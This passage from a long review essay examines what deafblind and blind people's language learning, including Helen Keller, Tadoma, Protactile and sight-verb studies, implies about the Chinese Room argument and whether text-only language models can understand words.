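The four deafblind pupils of Meshcheryakov who graduated from Moscow University seemed to provide much more evidence. In 1989 the philosopher David Dubrovsky published a symposium that attacked how Soviet writers had presented them. He and his fellow critics said that none of the most successful Soviet pupils had been totally deafblind from birth, and they accused Ilyenkov of lying to the public about it. One critic, Sergei Sirotkin, was himself among the four graduates. Another, Igor Narsky, attributed the graduates' success to inborn gifts and remarked that many people with normal sight and hearing couldn't get through university.

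Bakhurst and Padden defend Ilyenkov, although they agree that three of the four pupils had not been deafblind from birth or infancy. They point out that no Soviet publication of the 1970s would have printed an article on the subject unless it celebrated Soviet science, and that Ilyenkov was trying to win money and support for the work. They also find it odd that the critics accept his weakest argument, that successful teaching shows nothing in the mind is inborn, and deny only that any of the successful pupils had been totally deafblind from birth.

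The pressure on Ilyenkov explains why he might exaggerate, but it wouldn't make an exaggeration true, so it doesn't help anyone who wants to use the graduates as evidence about the senses. When a pupil lost sight and hearing matters a great deal to whether language needs either one. Three of the graduates had sight or hearing before losing it, so their cases can't refute the claim that a person must *have had* one of these senses to learn language.

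Meshcheryakov held that a small child who loses both senses falls back to the condition of one born without them, whatever she had learned before, so a teacher faces much the same task. His evidence was that such children stop talking and lose their skills, and Bridgman did stop talking. But a child who forgets her words can still learn new ones more easily because she once had some, and the later record from American schools suggests that children who had some early sight and hearing did much better.

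### Reading speech from a face

Some of the best evidence about what touch can do comes from people who learned English through a method called Tadoma. The deafblind person follows speech much as Kåta followed Hofgaard's, with a thumb on the speaker's lips and the fingers spread over the cheek, jaw and throat. The American teacher Sophia Alcorn named the method after two of her pupils, Tad and Oma.

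Leonard Dowdy, who learned it at the Perkins school, lost his sight and hearing to meningitis at nineteen to twenty-one months. Unlike Keller, he had his remaining senses measured. A doctor found in 1936 that he had no sight. In a 1964 hearing test, he responded only to loud, low sounds. At 250 hertz, roughly the pitch of middle C, a tone had to reach 70 decibels before his better ear picked it up. At 1,000 hertz he responded with only one ear, at 100 decibels, and at higher pitches with neither. Much of the difference between consonants lies in these higher sounds, so he could not have followed speech by ear.

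Dowdy came to Perkins at five and understood about 200 words by six and a half. His teacher, Gertrude Stenquist, described saying "jump" with a child's hand on her face, then jumping and pulling the child up with her, often many times before the child connected the word with the action. As an adult, Dowdy assembled tail lights for lorries and talked to his workmates by banging Morse code on the table. At home he and his wife read braille magazines, stopping now and then to talk by finger-spelling.

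Researchers later tested a small group of experienced Tadoma users, and the linguist Carol Chomsky published a study of three users' language in 1986. *The implications of the tadoma method of speechreading for spoken language processing* (Reed, 1996) summarizes the findings on this group. People who became deafblind at around eighteen months could follow speech at slow to normal speeds "with reasonable accuracy", and many listeners could understand their speech reasonably well. Their English compared well in many areas with that of hearing people. Reed concludes that touch is enough to support the development of speech and language.

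This goes further than Keller's story, because researchers tested these people's English instead of judging it from their books or their teachers' letters. Touch evidently carried the structure of sentences for these users, which answers a sceptic who accepts that touch can link the word "cup" to a cup but doubts that it can convey grammar. But they, like Keller, had around eighteen months of sight and hearing first. There were also very few of them. In *See What I'm Saying*, the psychologist Lawrence Rosenblum asks a Tadoma user, Rick Joy, how many people in the United States use the method, and Joy answers by listing their names.

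### Children deafblind from birth

Children born deafblind vary widely in how much language they acquire. In *Communicative profile of children with congenital deafblindness*, Dammeyer and Larsen (2016) studied 71 of them, using a questionnaire and a standard scale of communication. Of these children, 41% communicated only by pre-verbal means, 42% used language but were behind for their age, and 18% used language without any delay.

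These figures are hard to reconcile with Vervloed and Damen's claim in *Language and Communication in People Who Are Deafblind* (2016) that congenitally deafblind children "seldom acquire symbolic communication". Well over half of Dammeyer and Larsen's children used words, signs or objects to stand for things, which is what symbolic communication means. Much of the disagreement may arise because the two pairs of researchers are describing different children. Dammeyer and Larsen found that 39% used visual sign language and 32% used spoken language, which a child can't easily do without some useful sight or hearing. Only 23% used tactile language. "Seldom" may be accurate for the children with the least sight and hearing and the most other disabilities, but it is too strong for congenitally deafblind children as a whole.

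The 13 children without delay therefore can't be counted as 13 cases like Marie Heurtin's, because some or all of them may have learned mainly by eye or ear. The children who used tactile language are more relevant to the argument about the senses, because they were using touch for language and had never had ordinary sight and hearing. But knowing some tactile signs is far from having the Tadoma users' command of English.

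Some individual cases fall between these levels. For *Exploring Language and Communication in an Individual with Congenital Deafblindness* (2009), Deasy and Lyddy filmed an Irish girl they call Amy at home and at school for almost a year. She often repeated the same routine of signs, which an observer might have dismissed as a meaningless habit. Her family and teacher copied it back to her, and over the year she lengthened it and added new signs. She also began using three-word sentences.

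One of Meshcheryakov's less famous pupils, Olya Sh., got further. Meshcheryakov attributes her deafblindness to an injury before birth. Her eyesight was about a fiftieth of normal, and she had a hearing loss of 95 to 100 decibels at the two pitches he reports. She came to Zagorsk at nine and a half, knowing signs and some finger-spelled words, after an ordinary school for deaf children had failed to teach her. In her third year at Zagorsk, she wrote in her diary about a party where she danced and annoyed a girl called Lida by bumping into her. By her fifth year, she was working through the sixth year of the school's programme. Because she could see a little, her case doesn't test what can be learned by touch alone, but she had never had normal sight or hearing.

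### Why many of these children don't get further

The missing senses are an obvious cause, though perhaps more because other people use touch so little than because it is a poor channel. Reed, Delhorne and Durlach (1990), in *Study of the Tactual and Visual Reception of Fingerspelling*, found that experienced deafblind people could read finger-spelling by touch very accurately at two to six letters a second, or 24 to 72 five-letter words a minute. A child whose companions spelled to her at four letters a second for four hours a day would receive about 4 million words a year, or some 80 million in twenty years. That falls within Xie and Alanwar's range for an ordinary person of that age. Touch could therefore carry enough language, but few families include anyone who can spell that fast or spend four hours a day doing it, and a deafblind child can't make up the difference by overhearing other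 people.

Adults may also fail to notice when such a child is trying to tell them something. Deasy and Lyddy explain that after a music lesson a child might refer to the drum by lifting a foot, because that was where she felt it. Someone who expects her to mime drumming may not see any meaning in this, and if nobody responds, she may stop.

Brain damage is the most likely explanation for many of the deafblind children who never learn to use symbols. Nan Robbins, a teacher at Perkins, argued in 1964 that a disease severe enough to damage both sight and hearing before birth is likely to cause other damage too. More than two thirds of the children in her department had conditions that were likely to harm the brain. She wrote that the school's "dramatic successes" had always been with children who became deafblind after birth, many of them through meningitis in the first year and a half of life.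 But she also noted that these successful pupils had received a full education, from about age five to twenty-one, while the children deafblind from birth generally had not. The two groups differed in schooling as well as in likely brain damage, so her comparison can't show how much each mattered.

The effects of late teaching can be mistaken for an inability to learn. Zana S., another Zagorsk pupil, had damage to her brain and senses from a difficult birth. Her vision was about a tenth of normal, and she had a hearing loss of 85 decibels. At ten and a half she could hardly walk, and she neither used nor understood signs. She learned the sign for the lavatory on her first day at the home. Within about a week she began to understand the signs for eating, sleeping and dressing, and after four months she understood her finger-spelled name. In her fourth year she washed a blouse, acted out for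 her teacher what she had done, and then, with some help, wrote an account of it, from fetching the soap to hanging the blouse on the line. Meshcheryakov nevertheless thought that the earlier teaching began, the better the result.

A young man known as Carl started much later still, at nineteen. *The Acquisition of a First Language in a Blind-Deaf Adult* (Rees, Kruger and colleagues, 2019), a case report first printed in 1974, describes how he came to a rehabilitation centre near New York at that age without any language. Meningitis at three months had left him profoundly deaf, with only light perception in one eye and about as much sight as Zana in the other. He had never been to school, and he and his mother communicated with simple gestures. In his first year at the centre he learned four signs, for "airplane", "boy", "girl" and "shoe", and used them only in lessons. An operation and a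 hearing aid then gave him some hearing in one ear, but he made little use of it.

When the staff began intensive sign teaching in September 1972, he learned about 40 signs in a week. By the following February he could give the right sign for 72 pictures, but he still used hardly any signs to tell people things or ask for what he wanted. He was rather like Bridgman when she could match every label to its object but did not yet know what labels were for. Two instructors then sat down with him and took turns asking each other for a book, signing "book please" and handing it over. On the third day he asked for it himself before anyone had shown him what to do. Later, when an instructor told him to write his name without giving him anything to write with, he signed "pencil please".

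By June 1973 staff had seen Carl use 38 different signs unprompted outside lessons, and he had made up combinations such as "shoe broken". In lessons he could produce sentences like "girl drink milk", but elsewhere he kept to one or two signs at a time. He had also begun to play jokes, pretending not to understand a request and then pulling the object out of his pocket. When a blind man at the centre left his coat on the bus, Carl told an instructor, went back and made the sign for "coat" on the man's body.

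Carl's case shows that a person can begin a first language at an age when many researchers thought it impossible. It doesn't show that such a person can master the language's grammar, but the report covers only the first nine months after his breakthrough. His case also isn't good evidence about touch, because he learned by looking at signs and pictures.

The selection of pupils makes the contrast between famous and ordinary cases look larger than it is. For years Perkins kept mostly children who learned speech quickly by Tadoma. As its deafblind enrolment grew from five in 1953 to 33 in 1963, it met many more children who did not learn that way. Meshcheryakov writes that before opening the home at Zagorsk, his colleagues had to pick out the educable children from the deafblind people they knew of. Earlier, many children born deafblind were missing from records of deafblindness because officials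 had classed them as "idiots". A Norwegian survey in 1976 and 1977 identified 202 deafblind people, of whom only 29 had been deafblind from birth, none of them over forty.

The famous cases still prove what is possible, but because they were selected, nobody should use Keller's to predict how another deafblind child will do. Selection also helps explain why a clean test is so rare. Only about 110 children in the 2023 American count were both totally blind and profoundly deaf, and not all of them had been so from birth. If cognitive disabilities were only as common among them as among the other children in the count, about 40 would have none. A researcher would then have to find which of those 40 had been deafblind from birth and well taught from the start.

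### A language made for touch

Most of the languages that teachers have taught deafblind people through touch began as languages for the eye or ear. Finger-spelling is another form of written English, and tactile signing adapts signs that deaf people developed to be seen. Sirotkin and his colleague Shakenova thought teachers could build on the gestures that deafblind children invented among themselves, and criticised the Zagorsk school for neglecting these gestures.

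In 2007, deafblind adults in Seattle began to communicate directly by touch, with each person able to feel what the other was doing. Until then, according to the review *From Contact to Conversation*, each deafblind person at a meeting usually had two sign language interpreters, who relayed even what other deafblind people in the room said, and often a third helper for finding the toilet or the food. Linguists now study the result, Protactile, as a new language.

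Protactile's grammar has changed to suit touch. *The Grammatical Incorporation of Demonstratives in an Emerging Tactile Language* is about demonstratives, words such as "this" and "that", which direct someone's attention to a thing. Sighted signers can direct attention by pointing across the room, but pointing into the air doesn't work between two deafblind people. Protactile users have developed ways to direct each other's attention through touch and made them part of the grammar. Touch can therefore establish which thing a speaker is talking about, one of the functions philosophers most often assign to sight.

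Protactile's first users had relied on sign language interpreters, so they already had a language. Their experience is good evidence that people can use and change a whole language through touch, but weaker evidence about how people learn a first language. *Bodily-sensory modalities are linguistic modalities* (2026), by consultants who work with congenitally deafblind people, proposes using Protactile's principles with this group. A child born deafblind who grew up among fluent Protactile users would have people talking to her by touch all day, as Sullivan tried to do alone for Keller. Following several such children would help show how much of the usual language delay comes from their missing senses and how much from having so few people to talk to.

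## Whether Helen Keller's case answers the Chinese Room

For her first few weeks with Sullivan, Keller spelled words without knowing that they were words. She later called this "monkey-like imitation". The computer scientist and philosopher Rapaport thinks she was then in the position of the man in the Chinese Room, a thought experiment meant to prove that running a program cannot make a computer understand language. Keller came to understand language, and he argues that a computer could do so in the same way. Two critics disagreed in print, and he answered both.

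### The man with the rule book

The American philosopher John Searle published the Chinese Room thought experiment in 1980. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, he was responding to claims that programs such as Roger Schank's at Yale literally understood the simple stories they answered questions about. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself alone in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a book of instructions in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, though he doesn't know they are questions. He finds the characters in the book by their shapes, follows the instructions, and passes out other characters that form good answers. The people outside conclude that somebody in the room speaks Chinese.

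If running the right program were enough to make anything understand Chinese, Searle would understand Chinese when he ran that program by hand. He still wouldn't, so running the program is not enough. He draws the general lesson that nobody can get semantics (the meaning of symbols) from syntax (their form and the rules for handling them) alone. Searle accepts that machines can think, since he counts the brain as a machine, but he denies that a machine could think merely because it runs a program.

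Harnad traces the symbol grounding problem to the Chinese Room argument. But his learner with the Chinese dictionary is trying to find out what the words mean, while Searle's man only follows the instructions in his book.

Many critics accept that the man doesn't understand Chinese but compare him to a computer's processor, which is only one part of the machine. On their view, known as the systems reply, the whole system of man, book and symbols could understand Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the book and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't know the Chinese word for "hamburger". David Cole and Ned Block reply that his head would then contain something like two people, one of whom speaks only English. If so, we can't find out whether the other one understands Chinese by asking the English speaker.

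Defenders of the robot reply concede more to Searle. They agree that a computer shut in a room can't know what a hamburger is, and propose giving it cameras, microphones, wheels and arms so that it can learn as a child does. Searle responds by imagining himself inside the robot. The camera's output reaches him as digits on a ticker tape, and the book tells him how to combine them with the Chinese characters. He doesn't know that the digits come from a camera, so to him they are just more meaningless symbols.

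The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that Searle's example shows only that a man reading a tape is the wrong sort of link between symbols and the world, and that another link might be the right one. Harnad points out that Searle can do everything a program does by following it, but cannot become a robot that way, because sensing and moving are not just steps in a program. This is a serious problem for Searle, because his argument depends on imagining that he does what the machine does and noticing that he doesn't understand.

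### One system for words and things

Rapaport calls his theory syntactic semantics. He defines syntax as the relations among the members of a single set, and semantics as the relations between two sets, such as words and the things they stand for. The theory has three theses.

One argument is that a mind merges its symbols and its representations of things into one internal system. Keller's representations of the spelled words w-a-t-e-r and d-o-l-l form a set, SYN, and her representations of water and of a doll form another, SEM. The links between the representation of each word and the representation of what it names are semantic because they connect the two sets. If the sets are combined into one, U = SYN ∪ SEM, the same links connect members of a single set, so by definition they are also syntactic.

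Without the thesis that a mind has direct access only to its own representations, this would be just a trick with definitions. A person looking at a tree can connect the word "tree" only with an internal representation, such as the visual image the tree caused. In a brain, both the word and the image are patterns of firing neurons.

We understand one thing in terms of another, and that in terms of something else, but this chain can't go on forever. Rapaport's remaining thesis is that it ends in a system we understand only through the relations among its own parts.

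His everyday example is Library of Congress catalogue numbers. He never studied the rules for them, but by using them to find books he learned that the first letter stands for a subject, a later letter usually for the author's name, and the last number usually for the year. Someone could object that he learned this from real books, but he answers that he had only his perceptions of the books, which were as much in his mind as his perceptions of the numbers.

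### What Keller learned at the pump

Keller had connected words with things before the day at the pump. Sullivan had taught her "cake", and when they came to "card" the next day, Keller spelled "c-a", stopped, made her gesture for eating, and pushed Sullivan towards the door to get some cake. Rapaport concludes that Keller already had a name for cake but not yet the idea of a name. At the pump she learned that some things in her world, the finger movements, were names of other things.

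He models the change with SNePS, a computer system that stores beliefs as a network of nodes joined by labelled arcs. Its imaginary speaker, Cassie, can talk about anything that has a node, but not about the arcs. In the network that represents Keller before the pump, an arc labelled "name" helps to connect the node for water with the word "water". Cassie can use the word to say that water is wet, but she can't say that "water" is a name, because naming exists only as a label on an arc. In the later network, naming has its own node, so she can say that "water" is the name of water. A general rule then lets her do the same for every other word she has.

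This fits what Keller did next, since someone who can think about names can ask for the name of a pump or a trellis. But Rapaport worked out both networks himself and leaves getting Cassie to learn the rule to future research. Although his model clearly describes what Keller may have learned, it doesn't show that a computer could learn it.

Rapaport also considers psychologist Herbert Terrace's idea that apes don't really name things because they use signs only to get what they want. A child will point at a tree and say "tree" without wanting a tree. Before the episode at the water pump, Keller used her own gestures to get things done, and most of her spelling was imitation. Afterwards she seems to have wanted names for their own sake. The man in Searle's room isn't trying to tell anyone anything with his Chinese characters. Rapaport thinks Searle left out this intention to communicate, and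 he would add it to the program. Searle would presumably answer that this only gives the man more rules to follow.

Rapaport admits a weakness in the comparison. The man in the room passes for a fluent speaker but can't connect the language with anything. Keller at this stage knew a great many things but fewer than thirty spelled words, so her problem was nearly the opposite of his.

### Ford's objection

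The philosopher Jason Ford replied in 2010 with "Helen Keller Was Never in a Chinese Room". Rapaport (2010) quotes and answers Ford's main points in *Yes, She Was!*

Ford says Searle and Rapaport mean different things by "syntax". For Searle, a relation between symbols is syntactic if it holds regardless of what the symbols mean. "When you get this squiggle, pass out that one" is a syntactic rule, which someone can follow without knowing what either squiggle means. For Rapaport, every relation within a single system is syntactic, including the link between the word "water" and a memory of water. Searle would call that link semantic. So when Searle denies that syntax is enough for meaning and Rapaport says it is, they may both be right.

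Rapaport replies that his definition is more general and includes Searle's. He points out that we can explain why "lawyer" and "attorney" are synonyms by saying that they share a meaning, or just by noting that either can replace the other in a sentence. A text-only model could learn from its training text that the words are interchangeable, but a reader could notice this without discovering that they have anything to do with law. Ford seems to be right about the definitions. Searle's complaint is that the man has no links between symbols and things, and he still lacks them if we call such links "syntax".

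Ford's main objection is that the man in the room lacks Keller's opportunity to connect words with things. Keller already knew water, and she could connect it with its name largely because Sullivan spelled the word while she felt the water at the pump. The man knows water too, but nothing in the room lets him connect it with a Chinese symbol. In Rapaport's terms, he has both SYN and SEM in his head but lacks the links between them. Suppose he has ten Chinese nouns and knows the ten things they name. He could pair them in 10! (3,628,800) ways, and merging the two lists gives him no reason to prefer any one pairing.

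Patterns among the symbols might also narrow down the pairings. When Rapaport first saw a SNePS network with Japanese words in it, he felt just like Searle's man, but he thinks that with enough such networks he could have made sense of them. He leaves open whether it would have been the intended sense. If he is right, the man in the room has more evidence about what the symbols mean than Ford allows, but only because he can compare the Chinese with a world he already knows.

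Ford explains the difference through variations on Searle's story. In one, the man sits inside a robot with a video screen and loudspeakers, and also receives Chinese characters. If the same character arrives whenever a dog appears on the screen, he can guess that it means "dog". In another, everything the robot senses reaches him as more Chinese text, so he never sees the dog. Ford thinks the man could then come to understand Chinese only by magic.

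Ford does the same with the man who has memorised the book and left the room. Somebody gives this man Chinese symbols and puts his hand in water. He can't be sure what the symbols mean, but he can narrow it down to something like "water", "wet and cold" or "I am now putting your hand in water". Ford then replaces the water with finger-spelling, so somebody spells "w-a-t-e-r" into the man's hand as he receives the symbols. Unless he can read finger-spelling, he learns only that one meaningless string goes with another.

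### Is a sense signal just another symbol?

Ford attributes the versions without a screen or water to Rapaport, who says he never held them. Rapaport agrees that the man needs visual, tactile and other input, and does not claim that anyone could learn everything about hamburgers by reading about them. He also finds Searle's idea of machine vision odd. Searle once wrote that a standard computer model of vision would end by printing a sentence saying that a car was coming, but a useful system would get out of the car's way. A computer uses one code for the letters in text and another for the colours of pixels in pictures, and Rapaport thinks meaning lies in the links between them.

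The man in Searle's original room has no camera and no water. If he needs them to understand, as this reply suggests, then Keller's case doesn't answer the original argument and could at most support the robot reply. Even there it is weak support by itself, because Searle never doubted that a human being with a brain and working hands can learn what "water" means. Her case helps only if what her brain did was manipulate symbols, which Searle denies.

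Ford and Rapaport agree that the man could learn Chinese if he had meaningful experiences and could connect them with the symbols, but they disagree about what makes an experience meaningful. Ford thinks it must have meaning before any program works on it, and Searle holds that only something with the biological powers of a brain can produce such meaning. Rapaport finds Searle's claim empty because Searle identifies those powers only as the ones that produce perception, understanding and so on. Rapaport thinks a mind either starts with some innate ideas or treats the first signals it receives as background for interpreting later ones.

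He adds that even pictures need interpreting. Australian Aboriginal paintings typically show things from above, so someone used to them might take a Western painting of a standing horse for a horse lying on its side. But that viewer has still recognised a horse, so the example shows only that people can misread a picture. It doesn't show that a picture is as meaningless as an unknown Chinese character until somebody links it to something else.

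In 2018, the cognitive scientist Cem Bozşahin asked how Keller knew that the water was the meaning and the spelling was the sign. If only formal symbols can enter a Chinese Room, she couldn't have known. Rapaport (2018), in *Computers Are Syntax All the Way Down*, accepts this. He says that only neuron firings caused by the water entered Keller's brain, and that the spelling reached her brain in the same way. The water served as the meaning because she was already familiar with it. Rapaport grew up in New York and didn't see a real rabbit until much later, so for him the familiar things were the word "rabbit" and pictures of rabbits.

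Keller's case shows, as a hearing and sighted child's would not, that a signal doesn't become a meaning by arriving through a special channel. Keller received both objects and the words for them through the skin of her hands. A child who sees a dog and hears the word "dog" might make us think that meanings come in through the eyes and words through the ears.

But the water and the spelling differed in more than their role, even though both reached Keller through touch. *Metric-Topology Factorization* describes the water as a continuous signal that varies in many ways at once, and the spelling as a short, repeatable pattern of separate units. Keller could also act on the water, for example by tipping the mug and feeling it get lighter. The spelling depended on English convention, and Sullivan could have spelled "milk" without changing the water. Harnad stresses that Keller learned her first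 categories with "intact sensorimotor capacities", which means she could move and handle things normally as well as feel them.

Rapaport accepts that real water caused the firings in Keller's brain, but he has held since 1988 that understanding language does not require such a link, because the mind has no access to it. His original paper illustrates this with a twin of Keller on a planet where a different chemical feels exactly like water. Rapaport says "water" would mean the same thing to both girls, the "wonderful cool something" flowing over the hand. This makes sense for meaning as a person grasps it from the inside, but it leaves out reference, since the two girls are talking about different liquids. Coelho Mollo and Millière, whose concern is reference, argue that connecting words with a system's sensory and motor representations does not solve the grounding problem. Connecting "water"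 with an inner representation of coolness does not explain what makes that representation about anything outside.

### What this means for a model that only reads

If Rapaport is right that a sense signal is just another symbol, handling only symbols doesn't by itself rule out a text-only model's understanding language, since people also handle only symbols. It also wouldn't matter in principle whether the model's representation of water came from contact with water. But the model would still need something inside it that could play the role Keller's familiarity with water played, and it would have to build this from text.

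One of Rapaport's examples shows how much a program can learn about a word from text. A program built on SNePS received lines adapted from Thomas Malory's tales of King Arthur, in which a white "brachet" bites a hart and a knight picks it up and rides away with it. The program also had background statements, such as "Only hounds bay." It inferred that a brachet is a small, white, valuable hound that can bite, bay and hunt. The *Oxford English Dictionary* has "a kind of hound which hunts by scent", so the program did well without ever having perceived a dog. But it related a new word to statements that people had already supplied, and Rapaport thinks some words require more. He says a system's network for "red" should include a node for the sensation of redness. A text-only model has no such sensation, so his theory seems to imply that it could understand "attorney" better than "red".

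If a sense signal is more than a symbol, a text-only model is like the man in Ford's robot who receives everything as Chinese text, except that the model lacks even his memories of dogs. People who take this view still disagree about whether adding a camera would help. Searle thinks it would only supply more digits, while defenders of the robot reply think it could allow the model to understand.

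On either view, Keller's success is not evidence that text alone is enough, because neither she nor any other deafblind person learned from text alone. Rapaport mentions that by the age of five she could fold and sort clean laundry, and that she found her way around outdoors partly by smell. She learned that the sea is salty by tasting it, because nobody had thought to tell her. A text-only model has been trained on many statements that the sea is salty, but it has never tasted anything. Someone who thinks that such models understand nothing can therefore accept every fact about Keller's education.

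Rapaport observes that Keller learned much more of what she knew from descriptions than most people do. She was most like a text-only learner when she read about things she could never touch, such as colours and stars. Even then, she could use words she had learned through her hands to understand the new ones. When she read that the sun is hot and far away, she already knew how it felt to be warm and to walk a long way.

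## How blind people learn what colour and sight words mean

When Keller read about colours, she had only other words to go on. A person born blind is in that position with colour all her life, though she can hear and so learns to talk from ordinary conversation. Keller's teacher could teach her the word "water" by letting her feel water, but nobody can teach a blind child "red" that way. Colour has no counterpart in touch or hearing, as Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, so most of what a blind person knows about it must come from what people say.

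Locke expected a blind person to learn very little about colour from what other people say. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) retell his example of a blind person who learns that marigolds are yellow and can repeat it, but thinks "yellow" is how a marigold feels. The psychologist Alfonso Caramazza, who is more hopeful, told the Harvard Gazette (2019) that a blind person learns about red as the rest of us learn about quarks or justice, from descriptions and from hearing people use the word. But most of us know very little about quarks, so his comparison leaves open how much a blind person learns.

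### Looking with the hands

The psychologists Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman studied young blind children for their book *Language and Experience* (1985). Bedny, Koster-Hale and colleagues (2019) describe some of their results in *There's more to "sparkle" than meets the eye*. When told to look, Kelli, a blind four-year-old, held out her hands to examine something. When asked to keep her mother from seeing an object, she hid it in her pocket.

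Kelli therefore used "look" in one way for herself and understood that seeing was different for her mother. She also seems to have known that covering an object stops people from seeing it. If she had thought that her mother saw by touching, she could have moved the object out of reach.

She also understood that physical things have colours and ideas don't, and that people can perceive colours only with their eyes. She could say that her dog was golden, milk was white and grass was green. She did not make Locke's mistake of confusing a colour with a texture.

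Landau and Gleitman proposed that children learn "look" and "see" partly from sentence structure. English speakers say "look at the dog" but not "see at the dog", and "I see that it's raining" but not "I look that it's raining". A child who already understands "I know that it's raining" can guess from hearing "see" in the same pattern that seeing has to do with finding things out. The "at" after "look" suggests that looking is something a person does towards an object, as in "point at".

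Kelli can't work out which sense is involved from sentence structure, since people also "hear that" and "feel that" something is so. She must have learned this another way, perhaps by noticing that her mother knew what was on the far side of a room without going there. Blind children start to use both verbs at about the same age as sighted children, so lack of sight doesn't seem to delay them much.

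### Glancing, staring and sparkling

"Look" and "see" are among the most common verbs in English, and blind children hear them constantly. Bedny and her colleagues tested whether blind adults also understand finer differences between words such as "peek" and "stare", or "glow" and "flash". They asked 25 adults blind from birth and 22 sighted adults to rate how similar pairs of verbs were in meaning, from 1 to 7. Rating all 2,041 pairs took each person six to eight hours, spread over several weeks. To check that people were paying attention, the researchers included vegetable names used as verbs, such as "to carrot" and "to potato".

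Any two groups of people will disagree a little, so the researchers also collected ratings from 266 other sighted people online and compared both groups with them. A correlation of 1 would mean that two groups ranked the pairs in the same order, and 0 would mean that their rankings were unrelated. For verbs of looking, the blind group's average ratings correlated with the online group's at 0.81, and the sighted group's at 0.84. For verbs of giving off light, the figures were 0.93 and 0.91. Individuals were much less consistent than these averages suggest, but blind individuals were no less consistent than sighted ones.

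Both groups separated long, intense looks such as "stare" and "gawk" from short ones such as "glance" and "peek". They also arranged verbs for light by brightness and steadiness. For example, they treated both "blaze" and "flash" as bright, but only "flash" as unsteady, like "twinkle". Kelli looked with her hands, but the blind adults distinguished "look" from "touch" and "feel". When nobody said who was looking, they apparently assumed the person could see.

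Blind participants agreed with one another more than sighted participants did about verbs of touch and sound, probably because they use these verbs more often. Since the test could detect these differences, it is less likely that the researchers missed one in the sight verbs. But nine of the 25 blind participants had minimal light perception, which might have helped them with a word like "flash". The group was also highly educated, most often to master's level, so the results are better evidence of what blind people can learn than of what they typically know.

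Someone could also rate "flash" as close to "twinkle" just because the two words appear in similar sentences. Bedny and colleagues think this is unlikely, because similarity ratings predict how people do on other tasks, such as deciding whether a robin is a bird, and because blind people also define visual words sensibly. When Landau and Gleitman asked a blind woman to define "notice", she explained that you could sit on a rocking chair and "not notice the color of it at all". She understood the subtle point that a person can have something in view and still miss it.

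### What blind people know about animals

Kim, Elli and Bedny studied how blind people learn what things look like, using animals such as the rhinoceros, which few people have ever touched. Blind people might remember what sighted people tell them, such as that elephants are grey. If so, they should know most about the features that sighted people find easiest to put into words. Alternatively, they might work out an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is.

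The researchers gave 20 adults blind from birth and 20 sighted adults cards with the names of 30 animals in braille or print. Participants sorted the cards into piles by shape, then by skin texture, then by colour. To measure how easily people can put each feature into words, the researchers took the sighted participants' descriptions of their piles and calculated the chance that two words picked at random from those used for the same animal would match.

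| Feature | Chance that two sighted descriptions matched | Correlation between blind and sighted sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.11 | 0.81 |
| Skin texture | 0.17 | 0.77 |
| Colour | 0.47 | 0.35 |

Blind participants did worst on colour, the feature that was easiest to describe. Sighted participants put polar bears, sheep and swans in a white pile, and pigs and flamingos in a pink one. No blind participant sorted the animals by colour in this way.

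The blind participants' answers on other tasks suggest that they were inferring an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it was. Asked whether various animals had skin, scales, feathers or fur, 45% of them said that rhinos have fur, as most land mammals do, and 50% said the same of hippos. More than half said that sharks have scales, as fish usually do, compared with 20% of sighted participants. Sharks do have scales, but they are too fine to see easily. Asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe had the most different shape, most sighted people chose the parrot and most blind people chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird.

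This kind of reasoning works well for shape and texture but badly for colour, since you can infer that a bird has wings but not whether it is pink. Kim and her colleagues concluded that blind people learn about appearance mainly by inference, and less by remembering descriptions.

Locke's writings suggest another explanation, which the researchers admit they can't fully rule out. Blind people have felt round things, so they learn about as much from the word "round" as anyone else does. When they hear that a polar bear is white, they can only connect the animal with another word, and such a connection may be harder to remember. Their good results for shape and texture therefore can't show what people can learn from words alone, because they had already learned by touch what shapes and textures are.

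### The dispute over word statistics

Later in 2019, Lewis, Zettersten and Lupyan argued in *Distributional semantics as a source of visual knowledge* that Kim and colleagues had been too quick to reject language as a source. They tested simple models that learn a vector for each word by predicting the words around it and have no built-in way of making inferences. To find out what a model had learned about a shark's covering, they measured how close the vector for "shark" was to the vectors for words such as "skin" and "feathers".

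The models picked the right covering far more often than chance. Their vectors also matched people's sorting to some extent, though much less for colour than for shape, and placed related animals near one another. To infer that ostriches have feathers, a blind person must first learn that ostriches are birds, and she could learn that from the words that tend to appear around "ostrich".

Lewis and her colleagues also tested the models on Bedny's verbs. The models' similarity scores correlated at 0.63 with blind participants' ratings and at 0.59 with sighted participants' ratings, while the two groups' ratings correlated with each other at 0.90. This simple kind of distributional learning can therefore explain a good part of how people rated verbs such as "sparkle" and "flash", but not all of it.

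In *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition of typical animal colors*, Ostarek, van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019) criticised a different part of the argument, Kim and colleagues' assumption that sighted people often mention what is easy to describe. They checked this in 750 million words of film and television subtitles. For 23 of the 30 animals, the colour that speakers mentioned most often was not the animal's typical colour, and only a quarter of all the colours they mentioned were typical. People talk about white elephants but rarely say that an elephant is grey. A blind listener who remembered every word could easily learn the wrong colour.

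Kim and colleagues replied to Lewis in *Inference is key to learning appearance from language* (2019). They agreed that language is probably a key source of knowledge about appearance and said they had never meant to deny it. In their view, language mostly teaches blind people what kinds of animals there are and what each kind tends to look like. If someone tells you that a "florb" is a bird, you can work out that it has wings. They also noted that, on every feature, blind and sighted people agreed more with each other than with the model, and that the model made mistakes no person makes, such as predicting that goldfish have feathers.

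The goldfish is a useful case because the two routes lead to different answers. The model relied on the contexts in which the word appears and chose feathers. People choose scales, as they would if they reasoned that a goldfish is a fish. This supports Kim's view that people reason this way. But the error came from one simple model, so it doesn't show how much a better learner could get from the same kind of data. Hauptman and colleagues report that GPT-4, trained only on text, correctly gives brown as the colour of aardvarks and pink as the colour of axolotls.

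Ostarek's figures are a more serious problem for the original argument. If sighted people rarely mention an animal's usual colour, we should expect blind people who learn from descriptions not to know it. The colour results therefore can't show that descriptions matter little. The remaining evidence for inference, from the hippo and giraffe examples, is fairly good. Ostarek and colleagues also seem right that learning from descriptions and learning by inference depend on each other, since a person has to be told that an ostrich is a bird before she can infer anything from that fact.

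### Working out colours from what things are for

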